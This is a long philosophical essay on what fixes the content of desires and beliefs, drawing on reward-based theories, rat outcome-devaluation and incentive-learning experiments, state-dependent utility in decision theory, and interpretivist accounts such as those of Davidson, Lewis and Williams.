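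Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) uses reward differently. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder thinks only reward is essential. To desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes the brain's reward system treat it as a reward. When Nora perceives that she is drinking, for example, the system sends a signal that strengthens the connections that led her to drink. Desires usually also cause action and pleasure, but experiments with rats suggest that wanting something and liking it can occur separately.

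The representation that sets off this signal must already be about drinking water, so the signal doesn't give it that content. Schroeder's theory is therefore a version of the attitude-only answer, with reward in place of action. On Pearce's view, Nora's desire represents drinking as rewarding, but Schroeder doesn't require her to have any thought about reward. The pill doesn't fulfill her desire to drink, since she isn't drinking, though she may have a separate desire for relief. When she gets bored with her puzzle, her reward system stops treating a finished puzzle as a reward, and she loses the desire without fulfilling it. The thirsty baby is harder for Schroeder, who needs another theory to determine whether the baby represents water or only a wet mouth.

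### Water in a bag, and what happens after death

Suppose Nora wants to have water with her on a walk, and a friend slips a bottle into her bag without telling her. She has what she wanted, but her desire doesn't go away and she learns nothing. Whyte can reply that with better perception she would have noticed the bottle. But Shojaeenejad imagines a paralyzed person who wants to eat cherries. Someone else puts the cherries in the person's mouth and moves their jaws and throat. The person eats the cherries and knows it, but hasn't done anything that the cherries could reinforce.

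Papineau and Millikan can say that Nora wanted water to be in her bag, whether or not she found out. Dretske can't say this so easily, because a bottle that nobody notices doesn't reward anyone. Nora noticed every bottle that shaped her habits, so her history fits both a desire to find water in her bag and a desire to have it there. Schroeder handles the case best, because he separates what a desire is for from what rewards the person who has it. Nora gets what she wants as soon as the bottle is in her bag, and it rewards her when she sees it.

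Chandler mentions two desires about events after death, to be cremated and for one's distant descendants to prosper. Neither event could end the desire or reinforce anything the person did. Whyte therefore doesn't count these as basic desires, and hopes to determine their content through beliefs. Thirst would fix the content of Nora's beliefs about water, and those beliefs would fix the content of the other desires they combine with. Chandler argues that this can't work. If a belief combines only with thirst, it can't fix the content of any other desire. If it also combines with other desires, its truth condition depends on what would fulfill all of them, so we would already need to know what those desires are for before we could use the belief to work that out. Whyte might answer by solving for the content of all the remaining beliefs and desires together, with thirst and a few other basic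 desires as the known values. But he would have to show that there are enough basic desires to rule out swaps like the one between water and sand.

Dretske faces a similar problem, because a person's own cremation can't be a reward that they learn from. Papineau is better placed to answer it, because he thinks concepts get their content from what they contribute to many different thoughts. He uses this to explain beliefs that could never guide a successful action, such as the belief that all one's actions will fail. A desire to be cremated could get its content in the same way, from concepts such as "fire" and "body" that people use in everyday thoughts. Schroeder can also say that the desire gets its content from these concepts. If Nora signs a contract with an undertaker, the thought that she will now be cremated can set off the reward signal while she is still alive.

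The desire to be cremated thus seems to need the kind of explanation Harman gave for the desire to bathe in Coca-Cola, even if thirst doesn't. Chalmers reports a similar division in recent work on belief and perception. Theories based on function are promising for perception but seem hopeless for concepts like "democracy", so several philosophers now use one theory for simple representations and build another on it for complex ones.

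### Present role or past history

The accounts also disagree about what a desire's motivational role is, and about whether it has to be a role the desire plays now.

| Account | What counts as motivational role | Where history comes in | Is it a conceptual role theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyte | Causing actions, then ending in a way that reinforces them | Nowhere | Yes, a wide one, but it starts from whole desires instead of concepts |
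| Papineau and Millikan | Producing the result that selection favored | Evolution or learning | No, a rival |
| Dretske | Making an outcome rewarding, which shapes behavior | The individual's learning | No, a rival |
| Schroeder | Driving learning, with action as a usual effect | Nowhere | It can be combined with one, since it explains only the attitude |

Donald Davidson's Swampman is an exact physical copy of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Suppose the copy feels dry, walks to a tap and drinks. Whyte can say that it wants water from the start, because drinking would end its thirst and reinforce what it did. Papineau accepts that his theory implies, against common sense, that the copy doesn't want water, since no process of selection has given its states a purpose. Dretske would also have to deny that it wants water, at least until it had learned something.

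Shojaeenejad counts this against theories that rely on history, and prefers to combine success semantics with a narrow conceptual role semantics. The narrow theory would explain what Nora's thoughts have in common with those of her double on Twin Earth, and success semantics would explain why only Nora's are about water. But the liquid on Twin Earth would also quench Nora's thirst and make her just as likely to go back for more, so Whyte's conditions don't single out water as what she wants. On a theory based on history, her thirst can be for water in particular, because water is the only one of the two liquids that she or her ancestors ever drank. It is less clear that a thirsty baby wants anything so specific. If the baby drank the other liquid, stopped crying and stayed healthy, we would have little reason to deny that it got what it wanted.

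## Rats whose food has lost its value

Rats can't report what they want, but an experimenter can make one of their foods disgusting and see which of their actions change. This method, called outcome devaluation, can distinguish a rat that presses a lever to get food from one that presses out of habit, even if the two behave identically while the food is still good.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind no matter what they did. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill after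 they ate the food. When the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. This happened both when the two foods came on separate days and when they alternated within a session.

The lever produced no food in the test, so the rats couldn't learn there that pressing now brought something nasty. The difference between the groups had to come from what they had learned while eating and falling ill. The control rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong, so general queasiness doesn't explain the difference.

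If reward only strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the rat presses out of habit, and its thoughts about food play no part. Such a rat would instead keep pressing as often as before until it got the bad food at the lever.

### When training makes a habit

Adams soon found that rats can pass this test after moderate training but fail it after much more. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati et al., 2011) reports that many later studies replicated this. Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats fail because they stop experiencing the connection between pressing and food, not because of the amount of practice itself. A well-practiced rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

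If so, the schedule on which pressing earns food should matter. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay and the next press delivers it, so extra presses gain little. Experimenters who want to produce habits still tend to use interval schedules, as in *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule still pressed less after free access to alcohol, even when they had trained for at least 100 sessions.

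But training can also make rats insensitive to devaluation very quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but had lost that sensitivity by the sixth. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* even started out insensitive.

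The evidence from people is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally. Only one earlier study had produced habits in healthy people through long training. Its participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, either in one session or in six sessions over three days. The five failures included attempts to replicate that study. So nobody can safely infer from the length of training whether an animal or a person is acting for a goal.

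### Combining a belief with a value

A rat that passes the devaluation test has learned at the lever that pressing gives pellets, and has learned elsewhere that pellets are disgusting. It then presses less, although nobody punished it for pressing and neither lesson alone would have had this effect. The rat behaves as though it had combined the two lessons, which is the pattern of a practical inference. This is enough to have a goal on the dispositional account, but not to reason in Brandom's sense.

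In a second test, the pellets keep their value, but the experimenter breaks the link between pressing and getting them by delivering pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press as when it does. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should then press less, even though it likes them as much as before. Together, the two tests show whether pressing depends on something like a belief as well as something like a desire.

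In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior. Their example of devaluation is moving the water in a maze and seeing whether a rat stops going to the old location. That is closer to the second test, since the water is as valuable as before and the rat only has to change its belief about where the water is.

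Devaluation also shows that the rat attaches the value to a representation of the food, which it connects with pressing. If it had attached the value to the lever or to the movement of pressing, getting ill somewhere else would have made no difference.

### Learning what food is worth

Rats often have to learn that hunger makes food more valuable and thirst makes drink more valuable before this affects actions like pressing a lever. Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, describes an experiment in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had ever given them a drink. Other rats, which had previously had the sugar water and pellets while thirsty,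 with no lever or chain present, strongly preferred the lever.

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, call this process incentive learning. On their account, an animal has to experience an outcome while thirsty to learn what it is worth in that state, because thirst doesn't directly change the value of the outcome the animal is working for.

Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and colleagues report that rats that fell ill once after having sucrose kept pressing for it unless they had tasted it again before the test. The rats in the 1981 experiment had several pairings of food and illness, so they could taste the food again after first falling ill. Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that night. The next morning he was thirsty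 and set off to find more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he saw the stalls.

Robert Rescorla found a conflicting result in rats that pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was followed by illness, the rats performed the action for that food less, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's apparatus had no panel.

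In one experiment, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight rats were made ill with lithium chloride immediately after a session with sucrose, which put them off it. The other eight received the drug six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had been put off it performed the later action less than the others did, but performed the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again after the illness reduced the earlier action and had no effect on the later one.

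Changing how hungry the rats are produces the same split between pressing the lever and opening the flap to the food. Rats that had learned to press while hungry, and had never eaten the food while full, pressed just as eagerly when full but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. Two observers, one watching only the lever and the other only the flap, would therefore disagree about which rats wanted food. A theory that identifies an animal's desires from its behavior needs a rule for which behavior counts, and it isn't obvious that either should take priority.

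### A sudden craving for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a change in the body can sometimes change a rat's behavior without any new tasting. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. The 12 rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled another lever that came before sugar water, and mostly ignored a third that predicted nothing.

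After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared, even though no salt came with it. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

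Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes a cue hard to ignore, from "liking", the pleasure of a taste. They measure liking by reactions such as sticking out the tongue, and disgust by gaping. The rats "wanted" the salt lever before they had liked that much salt. Wanting and liking weren't completely separate, since more than 80% of the rats also showed signs of liking toward the end of the lever's appearances. But if wanting doesn't depend on a memory of pleasure, an addict could crave a drug while knowing that taking it is unpleasant.

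This "wanting" differs somewhat from Nora's desire for water. She drinks because she believes that drinking will get her water, whereas the rats gnaw a metal lever even though gnawing it was never a way of getting salt. If the rats' desires were for whatever their behavior brought about, salt deficiency would make them want metal in their mouths.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) gives a formula for the pull of a cue. If we ignore later rewards, the pull is r + log κ, where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents its current bodily state. Suppose r is –2 for the salt lever. In the normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull is –2 and the rat stays away. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, so the pull is about 1 and the rat approaches. Multiplying r by κ couldn't turn avoidance into approach, because κ is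 positive and the product would still be negative.

But a general increase in κ would have made the other levers more attractive too. The increase has to apply to salt in particular, so the rats must have remembered what the lever predicted as well as how nasty it had been. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and think the lever calls up a memory of the salty taste, whose value the brain then recalculates for the body's present state. In the lever-pressing experiments, by contrast, the rat seems to use a value stored from past experience, which can be out of date.

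The salt rats also come close to the case that would show whether motivational role contributes to content. The lever still predicted salt, but its effect on the rats' behavior reversed. The most natural description is that they first disliked salt and then wanted it, which is a change of attitude toward the same thing and doesn't require the lever to have come to stand for something else. This favors the attitude-only answer for salt, though Pearce could reply that the rats had begun to represent salt as rewarding, which would be a change in content.

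Researchers do not agree on why the salt rats needed no new experience when the thirsty rats did. Dickinson and Balleine distinguish the effect of cues, which depends directly on bodily state, from the value of an outcome that an animal works for. Byrnes suspects that this distinction matters more to experimenters than to rats, and thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt followed immediately, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and open a flap. He suggests that innate circuits assign salt or water the right value for a deprived body, but respond only to what the rat expects within moments. The experiments on near and distant actions fit both explanations.

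### Whether hunger is a desire

Butlin (2017) argues from incentive learning in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* that drives such as hunger aren't desires, because the two influence action in different ways. Matthen explains in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that, on this argument, hunger acts more indirectly, by changing what an animal finds rewarding. A rat that eats pellets while hungry learns that they are good in that state. It then combines this learned desire for pellets, rather than its hunger, with "pressing gives pellets".

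Butlin presents this as an advantage over Schroeder's theory, on which hunger is a passing desire derived from a standing one. Schroeder attributes the standing desire to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps keep the body's energy supply steady. Matthen rejects both views and holds that hunger is simply a desire to eat. A hungry person has a reason to eat without any further premise, though they can put off lunch to attend a student's oral exam. Hunger also helps people learn. A hungry visitor who finds delicious food down an obscure street will be more likely to go that way when hungry again. The reward seems to be the food itself, whereas Schroeder's view implies that it is the later recovery of blood sugar.

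These are good reasons to count human hunger as a desire, but they don't explain the rats at the lever. Rats that had learned to press while full knew that pressing led to something they could eat. If hunger were a desire to eat, they should have pressed faster as soon as they were hungry, and they didn't. Matthen also mentions a hungry dog that eats what is in its bowl, but hunger directly affects rats too when they are right next to food. Butlin therefore seems to be right about actions further from the food, such as pressing the lever. Adults may find it hard to notice the difference, because they have eaten most of their usual foods both hungry and full.

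If thirst works like hunger, this is a problem for Whyte, whose account starts from basic desires such as thirst. On Butlin's view, thirst isn't a desire for anything, and an animal acquires the desire for water later, by drinking.

### Pellets, taste or calories

These experiments can show which of two outcomes an animal is working for. Rescorla's rats cut back more on the action that had earned the food paired with illness than on the action that had earned the other food, so they weren't just working for food in general. But illness after a pellet makes everything about the pellet less desirable, so a rat would press less whether it wanted the pellet, its sweet taste or its calories.

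Making the rat full instead of ill gives different evidence that can be just as ambiguous. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, eight rats pressed less for pellets after half an hour with either the same pellets or their ordinary chow. The effect of the chow could mean that they had been working for calories, or equally that they had been working for a sweet taste, which may be less attractive on a full stomach.

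A better experiment would separate taste from calories. Experimenters could offer a sweetener without calories, or put food directly into the stomach so that the rat gets calories without the taste. A similar test is possible with salt, because lithium chloride tastes much like table salt to a rat but contains no sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models rats that are short of sodium and can drink either solution. If such rats drink both equally at first, they probably want the taste. The test has to be short because lithium chloride is also the drug used to make rats ill in devaluation experiments.

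Each such test rules out some descriptions of what the rat wants and leaves others open. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that a goal groups together the experiences an animal treats as equally good. For a rat that cares only about reaching food, all routes equally likely to get it there belong to one group. On this proposal, experimenters could learn more about a rat's goal by replacing the pellets with various substitutes and seeing which ones it works equally hard for. But Amir and colleagues warn that animals may not represent a task as the experimenter does. A rat that accepts every sweet pellet and refuses every bitter one might want sweetness, or it might want pellets and take bitterness as a sign that something is wrong with them.

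## A bettor whose choices fit several pairs of belief and desire

Nora reaches for a glass of clear liquid and drinks from it. She probably wants water and believes the glass contains water, but she would do the same if she wanted gin and believed it contained gin. Her action is evidence about her belief and desire together, so an observer who is wrong about both can still explain what she did. Similarly, we can tell what a rat wants from its pressing a lever only if we know what it expects the press to produce.

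Decision theorists have worked out how far this tradeoff can go when beliefs and desires come in degrees. They represent the strength of a belief by a probability, and how much a person values an outcome by a number called its utility. To find an option's expected utility, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results, as in the earlier case of the glass that might contain vinegar. In the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

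In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage tried to show how an observer could work backward from a bettor's choices to both sets of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the idea with a coin. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely, as long as the prize is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands. Savage proved that preferences meeting certain conditions fit only one set of probabilities, but his proof relies on the same assumption about value.

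### Betting on rain

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a pound has a utility of 1 for her whatever the weather. Her neighbor sells umbrellas and is fairly sure it will rain. The neighbor values a pound less on a wet day, when business is good, than on a dry one.

| | Nora | Umbrella seller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of a pound in rain | 1 | 0.625 |
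| Probability × value, rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of a pound in dry weather | 1 | 2.5 |
| Probability × value, dry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bet that pays £10 if it rains and costs £8 if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 – 0.5 × 8 = 1 for Nora and 0.8 × 6.25 – 0.2 × 20 = 1 for the seller. They will agree about every other bet on the weather too, because their choices depend only on the products of probability and utility, which are the same for both.

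Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, since the value of a pound depends on the state of the world. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how general the problem is. If a person's choices fit probabilities p and utilities u, they also fit any other probabilities q, as long as none of them is zero and the utilities in each state are multiplied by p/q for that state. Both pairs fit the same choices because q × (p/q) × u = p × u. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could therefore attribute the same beliefs, such as that all states are equally likely, to everyone who meets Savage's conditions, and explain all the differences in their behavior by their desires.

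Offering bets in something other than money might not help the observer identify the seller's beliefs and desires. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adapts an example from Schervish and his colleagues that shows why. Suppose a dollar will be worth one pound if the first of two parties wins an election and two pounds if the second does. Someone who is equally happy to win a pound in either case seems to think that the parties have equal chances. They would also need two dollars if the first party won to match one dollar if the second did. An observer who assumed that dollars keep their value would therefore conclude that the first party's chance was 1/3 and the second's was 2/3. The bets show that pounds and dollars can't both keep their value, but not which of them does, if either.

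The tradeoff affects beliefs and desires differently. As Baccelli notes, every description that fits the choices ranks outcomes the same way within each state, except in states that make no difference to the choices. Every such description also gives the same comparisons between gains, such as whether the step from £10 to £20 matters more than the step from £20 to £30. The choices don't show how much a pound in the rain is worth compared with a pound in dry weather. So Nora and the seller both want money, but they differ in how strongly they want it in each kind of weather. This example alone gives no reason to think either of them wants something else.

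### A husband's bets on an operation

The economist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter about a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mrs. Smith might want to know how likely he thinks she is to survive, especially if he is a surgeon. Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) describes four ways her death might affect him, and how each would mislead someone trying to infer his beliefs from his bets.

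- He might become more cautious, so that the utility of money is its square root if she dies. Suppose he gives her death a probability of 0.5, and gives a probability of 0.1 to some event that can happen only if she lives. With £100 at stake, he would rather bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With £9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. His bets don't even rank the two events consistently.
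- He might give up worldly things and prefer less money to more. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because he wouldn't want the winnings.
- He might be so devastated that money no longer mattered at all. He would then bet as if he were certain that she would live.
- He might go on enjoying money, but half as much. If he thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail, his products are 0.5 and 0.25, and Savage's method gives it a 2/3 chance of success.

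The first two reactions violate Savage's conditions, so an observer has some warning. The last two satisfy all the conditions, so an observer would have no warning and would attribute to Mr. Smith a precise belief about the operation that he did not hold.

Under a proposal by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, Mr. Smith would also compare imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "£50 and the operation has succeeded". The chances are stated in advance, so his own opinion of the operation doesn't matter. Suppose that, when told to assume her chances are even, he is indifferent between £50 if she lives and £100 if she dies. This suggests that a pound is worth twice as much to him if she lives. His real bets also give a pound twice as much weight if she lives. The difference in value fully accounts for this, so he must think her chances are even.

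The full method also requires him to compare "£100 and she has lived" with "£0 and she has died", but nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli concludes that when people can't influence the events they are betting on, no complete solution can rely on their choices alone. This seems right for people who maximize expected utility. Baccelli later found exceptions for some other decision rules. For example, a very cautious person might consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the one that makes it look worst. The probability of rain they use would then vary from bet to bet, so one fixed adjustment to the value of a pound in the rain couldn't always compensate. But this result assumes that the value of a pound in the rain doesn't vary from bet to bet.

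Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes should be described more fully. If the outcome is "£50 and she has died" instead of "£50", its value no longer depends on anything left out of the description. But Savage's proof needs preferences over every way of pairing outcomes with states, including an option that gives Mr. Smith "£50 and she has died" if she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an option on which someone drinks lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. It is hard to see how anyone's preferences about such options could be evidence of what they believe.

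### A second tradeoff

Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument against desire-as-belief, doesn't need impossible options. It assigns both a probability P and a desirability D to propositions, such as that it rains tomorrow. If a proposition X can be true in two mutually exclusive ways, X1 and X2, then

D(X) = P(X1 given X) × D(X1) + P(X2 given X) × D(X2).

The desirability of rain, for example, is an average of the desirability of rain with a picnic and rain without one, weighted by how likely each is if it rains. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that theories like Savage's need people to have preferences about gambles such as getting fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin can control the weather. Jeffrey's theory has the advantage of letting people keep their actual beliefs about what causes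 what.

The price is that preferences tell us less about beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that if P and D fit someone's preferences, so does any pair P' and D' with

- P'(X) = P(X) × (cD(X) + d)
- D'(X) = (aD(X) + b) / (cD(X) + d)

where a, b, c and d are numbers that meet three conditions. First, ad – bc must be greater than 0, or the ranking would be reversed or lost. Second, cD(T) + d must equal 1, where T is something that has to be true, such as that it either rains or doesn't. This makes the probabilities add up to 1. Third, cD(X) + d must be greater than 0 for every proposition X that Nora ranks, so that no probability is zero or negative.

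Suppose Nora's garden needs rain. Let X be the proposition that it rains, with P(X) = 0.5 and D(X) = 0.5. Dry weather also has a probability of 0.5, and its desirability is –0.5, so D(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (–0.5) = 0. Now let a, c and d be 1 and let b be 0. Then ad – bc = 1 and cD(T) + d = 1, as required, and the third condition holds if nothing she ranks has a desirability of –1 or less. The new values are:

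| | P | D | P' | D' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 |
| It doesn't rain | 0.5 | –0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | –0.5 / 0.5 = –1 |
| It rains or it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nora still ranks rain first and dry weather last. The order of any other two propositions X and Y is also unchanged, because D'(X) – D'(Y) is D(X) – D(Y) multiplied by ad – bc and divided by two positive numbers, so the two differences have the same sign. Her preferences are therefore the same on both descriptions, but her beliefs and desires differ. On the first, she has no idea whether it will rain and would be as pleased by rain as disappointed by dry weather. On the second, she expects rain, would be only mildly pleased by it, and dreads dry weather.

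Preferences still provide some information about probabilities. Broome describes a way to test whether two propositions are equally likely, provided they exclude each other and are equally desirable. He combines each with a third proposition that excludes both and differs from them in desirability. If "the first or the third" is as desirable as "the second or the third", the first two must be equally likely. Bolker's transformation never changes this result, since it multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same amount. It does change how likely good things are compared with bad ones.

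The transformation can't change any probabilities in one case, where desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case, cD(X) + d would be negative for some proposition X unless c were 0. With c at 0, the second condition makes d equal to 1, so P' is the same as P. But Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are good reasons for people not to have such unlimited desires, so this case doesn't solve the problem for most people.

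Joyce's remedy is to stop trying to derive beliefs from preferences and to give an agent two rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent would like to learn that they are true and the other by how confident the agent is in them. If the confidence ranking meets certain conditions, a theorem that Villegas proved in 1964 implies that only one probability function fits it. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2015), two probability functions that order all the propositions in an infinite domain alike must be the same function. In Nora's case, one comparison rules out the second description. If she is no more confident that it will rain than that it won't, she can't give rain a probability of 0.75.

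Joyce also has a good argument that the second ranking isn't just a convenience. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think that some events were unlikely and that some things were evidence for others, but would have no preferences from which anyone could work out those beliefs. Stranger still, if preferences determined beliefs, people with mild desires would be unable to hold some opinions about whether good or bad things were more likely, just because they didn't care enough about the difference.

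### When two descriptions are the same

Lyle Zynda suggested a third kind of alternative, in which the decision rule changes too. He replaces each probability p with a number bel = 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The new rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by its bel, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. Since bel × u – u = 9pu, the total is always nine times the expected utility, and the options keep the same ranking. For Nora's bet on the weather, rain and dry weather each have a bel of 5.5, so the bet comes to (55 – 10) + (–44 + 8) = 9, which is nine times its expected utility of 1.

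Zynda's numbers aren't probabilities, since the numbers for Nora's beliefs about rain and dry weather add up to 11. If people could equally well have beliefs of this kind, it would be hard to argue from their choices that their beliefs follow the laws of probability. But the new numbers might be another way of writing the same beliefs, as 50 degrees Fahrenheit is another way of writing 10 degrees Celsius.

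In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott compares Zynda's function with several other transformations of p. One replaces p with 10 to the power of p. We would then multiply the numbers for A and B, instead of adding them, to find the number for "A or B" when A and B exclude each other. Another transformation, p − sin(3πp)/10, turns 0.5 into 0.6 but keeps the numbers in the same order. These examples suggest that to tell whether two descriptions ascribe the same psychology, we need to know not only the numbers but also which relations between beliefs they are supposed to represent, and whether both descriptions preserve those relations.

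By this standard, Zynda's description and the usual one can easily count as the same. Each probability corresponds to exactly one value of bel, and we can translate every relation between probabilities into a relation between those values. It would also be too generous to count two descriptions as the same whenever some choice of utilities and decision rule makes them fit the same behavior. Nora and the umbrella seller would then have the same beliefs about rain, even though Nora thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and the seller doesn't. No translation of numbers could turn her beliefs into the seller's, because it would have to turn 0.5 into 0.8 for rain and into 0.2 for dry weather.

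The brain of a person with Zynda's beliefs might still work differently, perhaps because it actually subtracted the utility at each step. That would be a difference in how the person reached a decision, but it is much less clear that they would believe or want anything different.

### Charity and humanity

Interpretivism is the view that an agent's beliefs and desires are those that best make sense of what it does. Ties are harder for interpretivists than for other philosophers, who can say that one of two descriptions of Nora is true even if nobody can tell which. Interpretivists can't say this, because if both descriptions make equally good sense of what she does, nothing else could make one right and the other wrong. Donald Davidson accepted that some of this indeterminacy would remain and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison suits Zynda's example, but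 not the umbrella seller.

According to Chalmers's *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, the most familiar version of the view attributes to people the beliefs and desires that would make their actions likely to satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. But the interpretation that Nora wants gin and thinks she has some meets this requirement just as well as the interpretation that she wants water. Whyte's attempt to explain beliefs by successful action had the same problem when we swapped water and sand. Interpretivists therefore add further constraints.

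Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should make people's beliefs mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. If the glass contains water, charity favors the belief that it contains water. But suppose a prankster has filled a water bottle with gin, and Nora pours herself a glass from it. If we only counted true beliefs, we would have to say that she thinks it is gin. Davidson allowed for mistakes that are easy to explain, and Richard Grandy's principle of humanity makes this allowance central. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that people like us would have in Nora's position, and most of us would expect a water bottle to contain water.

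David Lewis's version is close to Grandy's. He thought an interpretation should give people the beliefs they ought to have, given their evidence, and the desires they ought to have, given their lives so far. He later added that some contents are more natural than others, so an interpreter should prefer "water" to "water before next Tuesday and gin afterward" if both fit what Nora does.

Such principles can also help with degrees of belief and desire. If Nora has seen a forecast that gives rain an even chance, she should probably believe it. The principle of humanity does better than Savage's method in the case of Mr. Smith, since most people would expect a man to enjoy money less after his wife's death, though they wouldn't know exactly how much less. But if Mr. Smith is an unreasonable optimist who would enjoy money just as much without her, an interpreter might attribute reasonable beliefs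 and a reduced enjoyment of money to him and be wrong about both. The principle is more plausible as a good guide to what people believe and want than as an account of what makes them believe and want it.

### Nora's bubble

Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) gives the most developed recent version of interpretivism. Williams uses interpretation to explain only some content. He uses Karen Neander's theory to explain the contents of perception and of the states that directly guide action. Her theory bases these contents on biological function, much as Papineau's and Millikan's theories do for desires. Chalmers calls this kind of content source intentionality, because the content of other thoughts comes from it.

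Williams thinks this still isn't enough. People perceive and act on only what is near them, as if they lived inside a bubble. An interpreter could read Nora's thoughts about things inside her bubble in the usual way, but scramble what her other thoughts are about. For example, "water" might stand for water nearby and gin farther away. Her actions would fit this interpretation just as well.

Many scrambled interpretations preserve a person's consistency and means-end reasoning, because these are matters of structure. Williams answers that an interpretation should also make people substantively rational, which means that they draw reasonable conclusions from their evidence and respond well to moral reasons. For example, Nora has seen water put out fires nearby and concludes that "water" puts them out everywhere. Her conclusion is sensible if she is thinking about water throughout, but not if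 she is thinking about gin when she considers distant places. Williams prefers the interpretation that makes her more reasonable, so on his view she is thinking about water.

Chalmers replies that Williams can explain how Nora thinks about places outside her bubble without appealing to substantive rationality. If perception can represent two things as one meter apart, and thought can take over that content, Nora can combine such steps into the thought of something 200 meters away. Chalmers also doubts that having beliefs and desires requires being reasonable in this demanding sense. We can easily imagine someone with no morals, and with a little more effort someone who never learns from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who can't make the simplest deductions or never takes the means to any end.

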